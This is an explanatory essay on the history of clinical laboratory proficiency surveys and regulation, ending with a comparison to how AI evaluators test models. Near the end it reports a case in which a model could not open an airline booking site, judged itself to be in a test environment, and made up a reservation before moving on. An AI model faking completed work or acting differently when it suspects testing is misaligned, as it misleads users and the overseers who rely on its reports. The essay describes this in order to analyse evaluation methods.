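The chart therefore detects a sudden change quickly but gives a false alarm about once a month. However, its centre line is the laboratory's own average. Laboratory A, which reported about 111 for a true value of 100 with a standard deviation of 1.6, would have drawn its limits at about 108 and 114, and nearly all its wrong results would have fallen between them. If it had then bought a correct standard, its next result would have been about 100, seven standard deviations below the centre line, and the chart would have flagged the correction as a fault. More generally, Ehrmeyer and Laessig say that the average on such a chart is used to monitor drift, not to assess accuracy.

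The standard solutions that CAP introduced in 1951 dealt with the error that Laboratory A's chart would have missed. Its director could have analysed a bought solution as if it were a patient's specimen and seen that his own standard was weak, or calibrated with the bought one instead. When many laboratories calibrate with the same solution, differences between their standards no longer make their results differ. But a mistake in the central batch shifts all their results together, so comparing them with one another would not reveal it.

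Sunderman's monthly specimens tested the whole procedure, including the pipettes, the colorimeter and the arithmetic, and a good standard does not correct errors in these. According to the Wisconsin State Laboratory of Hygiene, the American Society of Clinical Pathologists endorsed this kind of testing in 1952, and about 2,000 laboratories subscribed to voluntary programmes, coordinated largely by the Virginia pathologists' society. CAP's history gives a lower figure of more than 1,000, perhaps because the Wisconsin figure includes other programmes. Even 2,000 was a small minority of the country's clinical laboratories, which Brooke, in *Quality Clinical Laboratory Services for the American People*, put at 12,000 to 14,000 in about 1970.

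Haemoglobin needed a different approach, because technicians could not weigh out a pure, dry sample of it as they could with glucose. But laboratories can convert it to cyanmethaemoglobin, a coloured compound that keeps well. Someone with good equipment can measure the colour of a batch accurately and send portions to laboratories without it. Eckfeldt dates CAP's standards laboratory for cyanmethaemoglobin to 1961.

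All of these measures were voluntary, so they helped only directors who wanted accurate results and were willing to pay for them.

### The mail-order laboratories

Some commercial laboratories had a business reason not to care about their mistakes. Time's *Larceny in the Labs*, probably from the early 1960s, describes laboratories in New York City that offered doctors all the tests they wanted for $75 a month and took specimens by post from thousands of miles away. A small, careful laboratory charged about $25 for one pregnancy test, while a contract laboratory's flat rate could come to less than a dollar per test. At least one firm's brochure suggested that doctors charge their patients the usual fee and keep the difference. Doctors chose the laboratory and could gain from its low prices, while patients suffered from its mistakes and usually didn't know its name.

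Morris Schaeffer, who ran the city health department's laboratory bureau, sent twenty investigators to these firms unannounced, with specially prepared blood to be analysed on the spot. Only one laboratory in three could do a blood chemistry test correctly, and only one in four could determine a blood group properly. The chemistry figure resembles the 35 per cent of satisfactory results in Pennsylvania, but Schaeffer was counting laboratories, not results, and Time does not report how close an answer had to be to count as correct. His method was better than a postal survey in that laboratories could not volunteer or decline, and they had little time to repeat a test until the answer looked right.

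The worst practices he found had little to do with analytical skill. Some laboratories ran a test that needed blood less than a day old on specimens posted from Los Angeles. One did clotting tests on blood collected in tubes containing oxalate, which stops blood from clotting. Others poured specimens down the drain and reported negative results, which the trade called "sink tests". A proficiency survey would probably miss these practices, because a laboratory that throws away its patients' specimens can still analyse the survey's specimen carefully. The city withdrew the permits of six laboratories.

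In 1965 CBS broadcast a national programme, with Walter Cronkite, on the poor work of certain mail-order laboratories. Brooke, an official of the federal National Communicable Disease Center, credits the broadcast with helping to prompt the bills in Congress to regulate laboratories that did business across state lines. Brooke writes that nobody had discussed laboratory error openly until then. Belk and Sunderman had done so in print in 1947, but the claim is a reasonable description of what the public had heard.

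### Medicare's conditions

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, began in July 1966 and gave the government a financial interest in laboratory work. Stanley Inhorn, who directed the Wisconsin laboratory at the time, later recalled that officials thought paying for health services obliged them to have standards. At that point only six states, New York City and Puerto Rico licensed laboratories, although most states and cities, as Brooke points out, licensed barbers and beauty parlours.

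The first rules were mainly about qualifications. *Certifying Independent Laboratories Under Medicare*, by Bierman, Myers and colleagues, describes how state agencies inspected independent laboratories (those outside hospitals and doctors' offices) and checked the education and experience of their staff. Directors without a suitable degree objected, so the Public Health Service let them take a written examination instead. The clinical chemistry examination had 60 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 36.

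Of the 414 directors who took the chemistry section of the examination in 1967, 351 passed. Across all sections, 70 of 457 directors failed to qualify their laboratories for payment. By October, the government had approved 2,527 independent laboratories and rejected 200. But the examination could not show whether patients' results were correct, because a director who knew how to prepare a standard solution could still have a bad one on his shelf. Medicare did not expect states to run or approve proficiency surveys until July 1968, and then chiefly for laboratories whose directors had no doctorate.

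Hospitals were largely exempt from Medicare's laboratory conditions. A hospital's laboratory qualified for Medicare automatically if the Joint Commission on Accreditation of Hospitals, a private body, had accredited the hospital, and the law barred officials from holding other hospitals to stricter standards than the Commission's. Brooke says the Commission's laboratory requirements were far below Medicare's. Brooke estimates that hospitals performed about 700 million of the country's 1,300 million tests a year and private doctors' offices more than 300 million, which left less than a quarter of all testing subject to Medicare's laboratory conditions.

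### "More than 25 percent"

In 1967 David Sencer, the director of the National Communicable Disease Center, gave Congress the figure that people remembered. Brooke quotes him as saying that erroneous results occurred in "more than 25 percent of all tests analyzed by these studies". The figure covers only the tests in those studies, which were proficiency surveys and not samples of ordinary work. If it applied to all tests, it would imply more than 300 million wrong results a year.

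Accounts differ on where Sencer said it. Brooke cites the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, and Time's *In the Lab* also reports that medical experts told that subcommittee that patients' faith in laboratory results was unjustified. Mahkorn places the testimony before a House committee on 2 May 1967, and the House did open hearings on the bill that day. Sencer probably gave the same evidence to both. Mahkorn makes at least one mistake, because she describes his fellow witness Wilbur Cohen as Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, but the official note to President Johnson's remarks at the signing that December lists John Gardner in that post.

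The studies behind the 25 per cent figure are harder to trace. Brooke says only that they covered various fields of laboratory work. According to Mahkorn, when Sunderman challenged the figure, Sencer's reply offered no supporting data except Sunderman's own results from 22 years earlier. The Wisconsin laboratory reports that the Pennsylvania survey was among the papers used in the Senate hearings. But that survey cannot have been the direct source of the figure, because about 65 per cent of its results were unsatisfactory or worse, and 15 per cent were gross errors. Sencer must have relied on other surveys as well, or combined several.

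Neither account of the dispute is neutral. Brooke worked for Sencer's agency, while Mahkorn was campaigning against laboratory regulation and relied on Sunderman's recollections. Both report that the 25 per cent figure met immediate resistance. Twenty-two pathologists submitted testimony listing technical errors in the government's evidence. Brooke writes that some groups called the figure too high or said it applied to laboratories other than their own, while others called it too conservative.

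Those who thought it too high had a good argument that results from the 1940s were poor evidence about 1967, because those results predated CAP's standard solutions, regular surveys and most use of control charts. Brooke does not give the other side's reasons, but some are obvious. Technicians took special care over survey specimens, and no survey counted a specimen that a laboratory had mislabelled or thrown away.

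Much of the disagreement could also have come from the limits. CAP was claiming at the time that 95 per cent of testing was medically useful, which sounds incompatible with a quarter of tests being wrong. Suppose, though, that both sides were describing the same laboratories and that errors followed a normal curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A limit of $1.15\sigma$ rejects 25 per cent of results, and a limit of $1.96\sigma$ rejects 5 per cent. The ratio is

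$$\frac{1.96}{1.15} \approx 1.7$$

so CAP's limits needed to be only 70 per cent wider than the government's to turn one figure into the other. An allowable error of 10 per cent for glucose instead of 6 would have been enough. The two sides were in fact using different surveys, so the limits need not account for the whole difference.

Brooke declined to take sides, arguing that evidence gathered since 1965 had made it unnecessary to debate the extent of the errors. That is a weak answer for a regulator. The surveys had shown frequent serious errors, which was enough to justify some kind of check, but whether a costly federal programme was justified depended on how frequent the errors were.

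### What the 1967 Act required

Congress made the Clinical Laboratories Improvement Act one section of the *Partnership for Health Amendments of 1967*, a much broader law on health grants and planning. According to Voteview's *90th Congress > House > Vote 137*, the House passed the whole bill by 394 votes to 8. The margin is weak evidence of support for laboratory licensing, since members were also voting for three more years of grants. A Senate health subcommittee held its own hearings five days later, and President Johnson signed the bill on 5 December.

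The Act prohibited anyone from soliciting or accepting specimens across state lines unless the laboratory had a federal licence for the tests in question. To get one, a laboratory had to

- run an adequate programme of internal quality control;
- keep proper records, equipment and facilities;
- employ a qualified director and supervisors;
- take part in a proficiency testing programme that the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare established.

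A licence lasted up to three years and cost at most $125 a year. The Secretary could revoke it if the laboratory failed to meet the standards, misrepresented itself or refused an inspection. Anyone who wilfully broke the law risked a year in prison and a fine of $1,000. The licensing rule was to take effect in January 1969 but could be delayed until July.

The Act did not define an acceptable survey result. Ehrmeyer and Laessig call it relatively vague on this point and say it left survey organisers to decide what was satisfactory. Participation was compulsory, but laboratories still used the results mainly to correct themselves, much as Belk and Sunderman had intended. A later review by the National Bureau of Standards found few signs that average performance had changed.

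Most of the country's laboratories did not need a licence.

| Laboratory | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Commercial or hospital laboratory that took specimens from other states | Needed a licence |
| The same, with accreditation at least as strict as the Act | No licence needed |
| The same, in a state with equally strict laws | The Secretary could exempt it |
| Laboratory that served only its own state | Not covered |
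| Doctor or dentist who tested only his own patients | Exempt |
| Laboratory testing applicants for insurance | Exempt for those tests |
| Laboratory with very little work | Exempt by regulation |

Mahkorn writes that the 1967 Act regulated 13,000 laboratories, but that would have been nearly every clinical laboratory in Brooke's count. She probably included laboratories covered by Medicare's separate rules. According to a National Bureau of Standards survey of about 1,000 laboratories, Medicare's independent laboratories did not normally hold licences under the Act.

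CAP benefited from the exemptions because the Act named it as one of the bodies whose accreditation could replace a licence. By mid-1969 it was the only private body to have adjusted its standards to match the federal ones. It held this position even though, as Time reported, the Justice Department had accused its members in the 1960s of fixing prices and trying to drive competitors out of the laboratory business. Pathologists who ran surveys and inspections knew more about laboratory error than most officials did, but they also had an interest in how strictly their own work was judged.

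Doctors' offices were the largest gap in regulation. Lawmakers treated a doctor's testing of his own patients as part of practising medicine, and Brooke expected the exemption to last for the foreseeable future. The commercial laboratories objected that error rates in these offices could be just as high. In 1988 Congress extended federal regulation to almost all laboratories, including doctors' offices, and the regulations under that law set criteria for acceptable survey results.

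Meanwhile, states passed their own laws, partly because a strict enough law could exempt their laboratories from the federal one. By about 1970, nineteen states licensed laboratories, their staff or both. Brooke thought some of these laws would lead to improvement and that others did little more than protect existing laboratories.

### Who decides what is standard

Licensing did not improve the materials that laboratories used. By the late 1960s many laboratories bought their reagents, and the same reagent from two manufacturers could give different results. In April 1968 professional bodies, manufacturers and government agencies formed the National Committee for Clinical Laboratory Standards (Brooke gives a slightly different name), on the initiative of CAP's standards committee. It planned to write specifications for reagents and equipment that all three groups could accept.

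Of its first fifty members, 31 represented industry, 16 the professions and three the government. Manufacturers had to be included because a specification they would not follow was useless. But they also made up more than 60 per cent of the members, and the consensus rule gave any group of them a chance to block a specification their products could not meet. Brooke does not report whether this happened.

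The National Bureau of Standards worked on a more basic problem, the purity of the substances used to make standard solutions. Both manufacturers and hospitals could buy impure glucose or cholesterol, which would make their solutions inaccurate. The Bureau could supply material with a measured purity, so chemists could correct for the impurities. If the certificate gave 99 per cent, a chemist who weighed out 100 mg would know that he had 99 mg of the substance. Brooke reported that ten of the Bureau's reference materials for clinical chemistry would soon be available.

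Calibrating with a pure substance does not correct a method, such as Folin and Wu's, that counts other substances in blood as sugar. Later programmes for cholesterol and for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over several months, therefore compared manufacturers' methods with a reference method using patients' specimens.

### Why the law took twenty years

The surveys clearly influenced the profession, as CAP's standard solutions and Sunderman's service show, but their influence on Congress is much less clear. Belk and Sunderman's figures had been in print for twenty years before Congress acted, and for most of that time there was no public national picture because CAP had withheld the 1949 results.

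The scope of the 1967 Act suggests that the surveys were not what moved Congress. They had found serious errors in ordinary hospitals, but the Act covered the interstate trade in specimens, which was the subject of the CBS programme. This was partly for constitutional reasons, since Congress has power over commerce between states and could regulate a mail-order firm more easily than a local hospital. But Medicare also let Congress refuse to pay for bad work wherever it took place, and Congress used that power on independent laboratories while limiting its use on hospitals. Commercial laboratories were an easier political target because they had scandals in the press and fewer defenders.

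Medicare set the precedent for federal laboratory standards and gave taxpayers a reason to care about them, but by itself it explains only the rules about payment. The 1967 Act applied to interstate laboratories whether or not Medicare paid them, and the broadcast that Brooke credits with prompting the bills came before Medicare had paid for any tests. Congress's interest in consumer protection probably helped too. In *Remarks Upon Signing the Partnership for Health Amendments of 1967*, Johnson (1967) also praised a bill meant to protect families from bad meat, so laboratory licensing was one of several consumer protections proposed at the time.

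The surveys seem to have influenced what the law required more than when it came. Federal officials based Medicare's first rules on qualifications, counting degrees and setting an examination. The Act added regular tests of a laboratory's results, which was possible because Sunderman, CAP and others had already shown how to run them. Ehrmeyer and Laessig describe the reasoning as an extension of the original idea: if a director could judge his laboratory from survey results, so could a regulator.

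Sunderman came to oppose this use of surveys, according to Mahkorn. He had some reason to, because a director whose licence may depend on the result has a strong incentive to give the specimen to his best technician. He would have no such incentive if he had joined the survey to find his mistakes.

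## Did laboratories improve once they were surveyed?

After regular surveys began in Britain and the United States, laboratories' results on survey specimens agreed more closely. It is less certain that the surveys caused this, or that patients' results improved by as much. Laboratories were buying automatic analysers in the same years, and most of the evidence comes from specimens that technicians knew were tests.

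### A specimen every fortnight

The fullest record of improvement comes from the British national scheme, which Whitehead ran from a Birmingham hospital. According to The Biomedical Scientist's *50 years of monitoring quality*, he first compared two hospitals in the city, then laboratories across the West Midlands, and started the national scheme with a government grant of £500. He planned for it to solve the problem in two years and then end. The first specimens went to 200 laboratories in July 1969, and by 1980 the scheme had 420 participants.

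Whitehead's survey was much faster than earlier ones. His staff posted serum on a Saturday, roughly every fortnight, twenty times a year. Laboratories had it on Monday and returned their results within a week. A computer analysed the results the next day, and the reports went out on the tenth day. A director who learned of a bad result could still look for its cause among the same reagents and soon check his correction on the next specimen. American laboratories waited much longer even in the 1990s, when federal rules set a turnaround of 60 days. Ehrmeyer and Laessig thought this delay was perhaps the biggest drawback of proficiency surveys.

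Each report also compared the methods in use. Whitehead reproduces the report for a laboratory whose glucose result was 3.20 millimoles per litre. The table shows six of the methods listed in that report.

| Method | Laboratories | Average result | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose oxidase, by hand | 69 | 3.70 | 12.6% |
| Glucose oxidase, older AutoAnalyzer | 99 | 3.69 | 6.7% |
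| Glucose oxidase, newer AutoAnalyzer | 62 | 3.68 | 7.9% |
| Beckman glucose analyser | 48 | 3.52 | 6.8% |
| Reduction, older AutoAnalyzer | 18 | 3.83 | 12.3% |
| Reduction, newer AutoAnalyzer | 14 | 3.91 | 8.3% |

Glucose oxidase is an enzyme that acts on glucose and very little else, while the reduction methods are chemically related to Folin and Wu's. The laboratory that reported 3.20 used glucose oxidase by hand. Its director could see that his result was low for his method, and that laboratories using the same enzyme in a machine agreed with one another about twice as closely.

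### The variance index

To follow laboratories over time, Whitehead needed a score that he could average across substances. He took a result $x$, found its percentage deviation from the average $m$ of the laboratories using the same method, ignored the sign, and divided by a fixed coefficient of variation for that substance. Multiplying by 100 removed the decimal point:

$$\mathrm{VI} = \frac{100\,|x - m|/m}{\mathrm{CV}_{\text{fixed}}} \times 100$$

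The laboratory that reported 3.20 was 0.50 below its method's average of 3.70, a deviation of 13.5 per cent. The fixed coefficient for glucose was 7.7 per cent, so the laboratory's variance index was about 175. A result equal to the method's average would have scored zero.

Whitehead set each fixed coefficient at the lowest value the participants as a group had achieved in the scheme's first two years, and did not change it afterwards. If he had updated the coefficients as laboratories improved, the average score would have stayed about the same and hidden the improvement. But the coefficients reflected what laboratories could do rather than what doctors needed. A result 5 per cent from the method's average scored 313 for sodium, 125 for calcium, 65 for glucose and 26 for bilirubin.

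A single score is weak evidence of how well a laboratory performs. If errors follow a normal curve and their scatter equals the fixed coefficient, scores average about 80, with a standard deviation of about 60. Whitehead therefore averaged each laboratory's latest forty scores, counting any above 400 as 400 so that one copying error could not dominate. Averaging forty independent scores reduces the standard deviation to about 10. A laboratory that measured all fifteen substances in the scheme would have had forty scores after three specimens, or about six weeks. One laboratory's average worsened sharply over a few weeks because of staff difficulties and recovered once the laboratory had solved them. A yearly survey could easily have missed this.

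### How far the scores fell

Whitehead's graph shows the average score of all the laboratories falling steadily from the 90s in November 1972 to the 70s in June 1975. He says it then fell more slowly, to about 60 per cent of its 1972 level by 1980. His other figures suggest a smaller improvement. His table gives a current average of 68. For that to be 60 per cent of the 1972 average, the 1972 average would have to be 113, but the scale of his graph stops at 96. Unless the table was already out of date, the fall was closer to 30 per cent than 40. For glucose, a fall from about 95 to 68 would correspond to a drop in the coefficient of variation among users of one method from about 9 to 6.5 per cent.

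Whitehead gives two reasons for the improvement. The first is that many laboratories changed to better methods. In 1972 a quarter still measured glucose by hand with a reduction method, and a third measured albumin by a difficult salt-separation procedure. By 1979 laboratories had abandoned both. The second is that laboratories became more precise with methods they kept, such as flame photometry for sodium and potassium. He credits internal quality control with some of the improvement and says the scheme helped persuade laboratories to change methods.

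That is plausible, since the reports showed directors which methods gave the least scattered results. But nearly every hospital laboratory in the health service had joined, so Whitehead had no comparable group outside the scheme. Some laboratories would have bought machines anyway to cope with more work. The laboratories with the largest workloads averaged 61 and those with the smallest averaged 83, a difference he links to automation. The average would therefore have fallen as hospitals automated, even if nobody had read the reports.

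The size of the improvement since the 1950s also depends on whether one counts blunders. On one of the scheme's specimens, 339 laboratories' calcium results had a coefficient of variation of 6.7 per cent, compared with 8 to 15 per cent in the tests that Wootton and King reported. After Whitehead's computer removed the four results more than three standard deviations from the average, the figure dropped to 4.0 per cent. Most laboratories had become considerably more consistent, but a patient could still receive a result as bad as the four that were removed.

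### The American reports of 1973

Two reports from the National Bureau of Standards in 1973 seem to contradict the British experience. Finkel and Rowen analysed results from 268 licensed laboratories and several hundred volunteers over the first two years of the federal programme under the 1967 Act, and found no meaningful change in average accuracy for any of thirteen substances. Finkel and Miller (1973), in *A Proficiency Test Assessment of Clinical Laboratory Capability in the United States*, surveyed about 1,000 laboratories and concluded that the federal programme had relatively little effect on chemistry.

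| | British scheme | Federal programme | Survey of 1,000 laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specimens | Twenty a year | Three every quarter | Two mailings in all |
| Comparison | All participants, year by year | Laboratories by time since joining | Different kinds of laboratory at one time |
| Measure of error | Distance from the method's average, ignoring direction | Difference from reference laboratories, keeping direction | Average error and scatter of each group |
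| Finding for chemistry | Average score fell | Average error unchanged, scatter usually fell | Federally tested laboratories no better than other large ones |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the measure of error. Finkel and Rowen subtracted the reference laboratories' value from each result, divided by that value, and averaged the resulting errors, keeping their plus and minus signs. Suppose four laboratories have errors of +12, −12, +8 and −8 per cent, and each then halves its error. The signed average is zero before and after, although the average size of the error has fallen from 10 per cent to 5. If laboratories' biases differ in direction, as they did in the early surveys, a signed average can hardly show an improvement.

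The scatter between laboratories is a better guide. Finkel and Rowen found that it decreased for most substances, with creatinine and the red cell count as exceptions among the licensed laboratories. The volunteers started with more scatter than the licensed laboratories on ten of the thirteen substances, but after eight or nine quarters they had less on seven. This agrees with the fall in Whitehead's scores, and "no meaningful change" is a misleading summary of the results.

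The smaller scatter is still weak evidence that individual laboratories improved. Finkel and Rowen counted time from each laboratory's first specimens, whenever it had joined, and the number of participants at least tripled over the two years. Only laboratories that joined early could have results from the eighth or ninth quarter. If these were more alike from the start, the scatter would fall in later quarters even if no laboratory changed. Finkel and Rowen had to assume that early and late joiners were equally good. They also knew that some laboratories had sent part of their specimens to another laboratory for confirmation, which would make results agree better without helping patients.

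Finkel and Miller's survey could not show change, because it compared different laboratories at one time. In microbiology, the federally tested laboratories misidentified 7.6 per cent of bacteria, compared with 19.9 per cent for the other laboratories. In chemistry, they did no better than other large laboratories. Finkel and Miller inferred that the programme worked for microbiology and had little effect on chemistry. However, the federally tested laboratories could have been better or worse than the others before the programme began. The law required one comparison group, Medicare's independent laboratories, to take part in a programme that their state ran or approved. If surveys improve chemistry, they should have improved it in that group too.

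The survey is more useful on the choice of methods. Finkel and Miller asked whether results agreed well enough for a doctor to follow changes in a patient who used more than one laboratory. The participants as a group met this standard for only one of seven substances, cholesterol, while those using the best methods met it for five. But only 13 per cent used the best glucose method, and only 6 per cent the best cholesterol method. This supports Whitehead's view that changing methods was a large part of the remedy.

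New York City came closer to a controlled experiment. Morris Schaeffer's group offered some laboratories workshops or visits from experts and compared them with similar laboratories that received neither, according to Finkel and Rowen's account of the group's 1970 paper. The bacteriology workshops improved results, but laboratories in the chemistry workshops improved no more than the others. Finkel and Rowen cite this work in their main text as showing no significant improvement between 1964 and 1968, but write in their summary that repeated testing alone seemed to bring some improvement. Even if it did, the comparison can't show this, because every laboratory in it was taking the tests. It can only show whether the workshops added anything.

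### Why few repeat failures prove little

When most laboratories that fail one survey pass the next, people often take this as a sign of success. Ehrmeyer and Laessig interpreted Wisconsin's 1994 cholesterol results this way.

About 3 per cent of the laboratories there failed both surveys, somewhat more than the 1.8 per cent that pure chance would have produced, so the first result did carry some information. A fifth of the laboratories that failed the first survey failed the second, compared with about a tenth of those that had passed. But this is what one would expect if some laboratories were always worse than others and none of them changed. If a laboratory has a fixed chance $p$ of failing any survey, the share that fails two in a row is the average of $p^2$:

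$$P(\text{both}) = \overline{p^2} = \bar{p}^{\,2} + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

If a fifth of the laboratories fail 35 per cent of the time and the rest fail 8 per cent of the time, about 13 per cent will fail each survey, close to the 15 and 12 per cent in Wisconsin.

| Assumption | Share failing both surveys |
|---|---|
| All laboratories equally good, failures due to chance | 1.8% |
| A fifth much worse than the rest, nobody changes | 3.0% |
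| Failures due to lasting faults, hardly any corrected | About 12% |
| Wisconsin, 1994 | About 3% |

The Wisconsin figures rule out the third possibility, but they cannot distinguish the second from Ehrmeyer and Laessig's explanation that some laboratories corrected old faults while others developed new ones.

Chance can also make laboratories look persistently bad. Ehrmeyer and Laessig report that 29 per cent of California's office laboratories failed two out of three successive surveys for at least one substance. A laboratory with a 13.5 per cent chance of failing each survey for a given substance has about a 5 per cent chance of failing at least two out of three. If it measures seven substances and the failures are independent, it has a 30 per cent chance of doing so for at least one of them. Ehrmeyer and Laessig do not say how many substances the offices measured, so some of the offices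 may well have had lasting faults.

Finding out whether a laboratory has a fault requires testing it again with more specimens. *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts* (Boone, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes how staff of the federal Centers for Disease Control visited laboratories that had done badly in the quarterly mailings. The staff reviewed the laboratories' procedures, used carefully checked samples to find the source of the errors, and helped to correct them.

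A large fall in total failures is better evidence of improvement than a low number of repeat failures, because chance alone should produce about as many failures the second time. New York State saw such a fall when it began testing laboratories on two hormones that control fertility. According to Rej, failures for one dropped from 19 laboratories to 6 within four months, and for the other from 10 to 1. He attributes this partly to better work and partly to laboratories that stopped offering the tests. Patients benefit when a bad laboratory gives up a test, but its departure also raises the average, which then overstates how much the remaining laboratories improved.

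### Specimens the laboratory does not recognise

All these scores could have risen simply because technicians took extra care with survey specimens, especially in American laboratories whose licences depended on the results. British laboratories had less reason to take extra care, because their scheme was voluntary and confidential, and from about 1977 a panel of laboratory workers wrote to poor performers to offer help.

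LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues (1977), in *Comparison of laboratory performance with blind and mail-distributed proficiency testing samples*, directly checked how far an open survey overstates the quality of routine work. They prepared urine containing drugs, to imitate specimens from addicts, and gave it to hospital administrators and methadone clinics, who forwarded it to their usual laboratories as if it came from patients. The same laboratories received identical samples by post as part of the federal survey. If a laboratory found a drug in the posted sample but missed it in the disguised one, the material could not explain the difference.

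A later pilot study of fifty commercial laboratories, *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (1988), found such a gap, with laboratories missing drugs more often when they did not know that the specimen was a test. On open specimens they did about as well as laboratories in existing surveys, so those surveys' scores probably overstated routine performance too. The blind part of the study was also very difficult to carry out. Disguising a specimen requires a plausible patient and a cooperative clinic, which helps explain why open surveys remained the norm.

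The gap can be smaller for other tests. New York State posted blood-gas specimens to laboratories and also presented some during unannounced inspections. Rej reports average scores of 91.6 per cent for the posted specimens and 87.6 per cent for the unannounced ones, so laboratories lost almost 50 per cent more points when they had no time to prepare. Preparation helps with blood-gas tests because a technician can recalibrate the instrument or replace an electrode before opening the parcel.

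Rej checked cholesterol results using leftover serum from real patients, a better check than a disguised specimen. Inspectors collected the serum after the laboratory had reported its results, so nobody could have given it special care, and the state measured it again by a reference method. Of the laboratories' results, 88 per cent were within 10 per cent of the reference value, compared with about 85 per cent on the state's survey specimens. Good survey scores for cholesterol were therefore not merely the product of extra care, at least in New York in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Survey results also predicted well which laboratories measured theophylline, an asthma drug, poorly in patients' specimens.

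These checks show how well survey scores represent routine work at one time, but not whether surveys improved that work. Showing improvement would require checks on patients' specimens before and after laboratories joined, and the same checks on laboratories that had not joined. A review that Westgard QC quotes concluded that no single study unequivocally showed that taking part reduced errors on patients' specimens, and that the case for surveys rested mainly on experience and anecdote.

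### When a whole peer group is wrong

A laboratory's score can also improve while its patients' results stay wrong, because comparison with a peer group hides any error the whole group shares. The variance index had this weakness. On Whitehead's glucose specimen, users of the newer AutoAnalyzer's reduction method averaged 3.91 and users of the Beckman analyser averaged 3.52. A laboratory that matched its own group's average would have scored zero in either group, though the two averages differed by 11 per cent. The result of 3.20 that scored about 175 against its own method's average would have scored 118 in the Beckman group and 236 in the reduction group. Whitehead acknowledged the criticism but replied that for sodium, potassium, chloride and calcium the method averages were very close to the values from the most accurate methods available. He also said the scheme was gradually adopting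 reference laboratories' values alongside the consensus.

CAP also graded mostly by peer group. In 1992 Tietz, Rodgerson and Laessig, whom Eckfeldt quotes, called this "an implicit endorsement" of methods that fail basic goals for accuracy. Grading this way also weakens the pressure on laboratories to change methods. Finkel and Miller had recommended setting the limits by what the best methods could achieve, so that a laboratory still using a poor method would risk failing.

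CAP's defence, as Eckfeldt presents it, is that the shared error may be matrix bias, caused by the processed survey specimen rather than the method. If so, laboratories that were giving patients correct results would fail when graded against a single target value.

If the limit is 10 per cent either side of the target and results follow a normal curve, Whitehead's figures imply that about 22 per cent of the newer reduction method's users would fail when graded against their own average. About 39 per cent would fail when graded against the average of all the laboratories, 3.66. The extra failures are fair if the method also reads high on patients' blood, but not if it reads high only on the processed serum.

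The defence is much stronger for some substances than for others. Rej sent New York laboratories both ordinary liquid serum and a freeze-dried version, then compared the coefficients of variation.

| Substance | Liquid serum | Freeze-dried |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Sodium | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Calcium | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| Creatinine | 10.4% | 44.9% |

For creatinine, most of the disagreement came from the material, so grading every laboratory against one target would have made no sense. For glucose and sodium, freeze-drying added no disagreement, so CAP's argument gives little reason to excuse a method that differs from the rest. The argument could still justify excusing a method with too few users to affect the overall scatter. Rej thought organisers should use peer groups only for specimens in which the material has such an effect.

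CAP nevertheless had its worst trouble with glucose, which it began grading against a single target around 1993. Eckfeldt recounts that a marketing executive at a major manufacturer thought this unfair to the company's method and urged all its American customers to leave CAP's surveys. CAP's president wrote to the company's chief executive to suggest a more constructive approach. Around 1998 CAP returned to grading against peer groups for most federally regulated substances. It then tried issuing two grades, one against the peer group for regulators and one against a reference method for the laboratory's own education. Most of its committees dropped the second grade in 2002, after some regulators began penalising laboratories for it.

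The scientific objection to a single target is sound where the material distorts results, but it does not explain why CAP gave up the educational grade. Laboratories could no longer learn of a shared error without risking a penalty. Fresh frozen serum avoids most of the distortion, and CAP had used it in 1994, at a cost of about $150,000 for 700 laboratories. Although this was little more than $200 per laboratory, the cost made the board very hesitant to approve another such study. By the time Eckfeldt gave his account, CAP was planning to send fresh frozen serum in the spring of 2003 to every participant in its routine chemistry surveys.

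## Do AI evaluators disagree when they test the same model?

AI evaluators have published very different results for the same model, but mostly because one evaluator changed its own method. There is much less evidence that two competent evaluators disagree. As of December 2026, no organisation seems to have run a true proficiency survey of AI evaluators. The closest equivalent is a comparison between two government institutes, in Singapore and South Korea. They agreed closely about how safely three models handled sensitive data, and less closely about how well the models did the work.

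### Matching the parts

An AI evaluator is an organisation that tests AI models and reports on their capabilities or behaviour. Some are public bodies. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Other evaluators are non-profits, such as METR and ARC Prize. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic also test their own models and publish the scores.

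An evaluator runs the model in a harness, which is the software, prompts and tools through which the model works on a task. The evaluator also decides how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance, for example by allowing more reasoning or more attempts. It then applies a scoring rule to the record of what the model did, often using a second language model, called a judge.

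| Hospital survey | AI evaluation | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Specimen | Version of the model | A developer can change the model behind a name |
| Analyte | Ability or behaviour under test | Evaluators often choose different tasks |
| Method | Harness and elicitation | The method can change what the model is able to do |
| Standard solution | Scoring rule | The rule may need a judgement about what counts as success |
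| Assigned value | Usually none | Nobody knows the right answer |

If a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that define it), the model is in one respect a better specimen than serum, because every evaluator can have an exact copy that never spoils. But evaluators can reach many of the most capable models only through the developer's servers, and there may be more than one version. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" one, presumably without some of the usual safeguards. Two evaluators could therefore both report on GPT-5.6 Sol but have tested different versions.

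A model can also behave differently because it is being tested. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the Singapore and Korean tests. One model could not open an airline booking site, reasoned that it was in a "demo/test environment", made up a reservation and went on to the calendar entries. In a hospital survey, the technician may know that the specimen is a test, but this does not change the glucose in it.

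The most serious difference is that a survey of AI evaluators would have no assigned value. A solution contains a certain amount of glucose whatever the laboratory reports. But the same model may solve a problem when it can keep its earlier reasoning and fail when it can't, and both results can be correct.

An AI developer supplying a model for testing also has more at stake in the result than a clinical survey organiser, who gains nothing from a high or low glucose reading. METR's confidentiality agreement required OpenAI's approval for its post. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information.

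### Two harnesses, one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions. The model has to explore each game, work out the rules and the aim, and plan its moves. The benchmark measures whether the model finishes and how many actions it takes. For comparison, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

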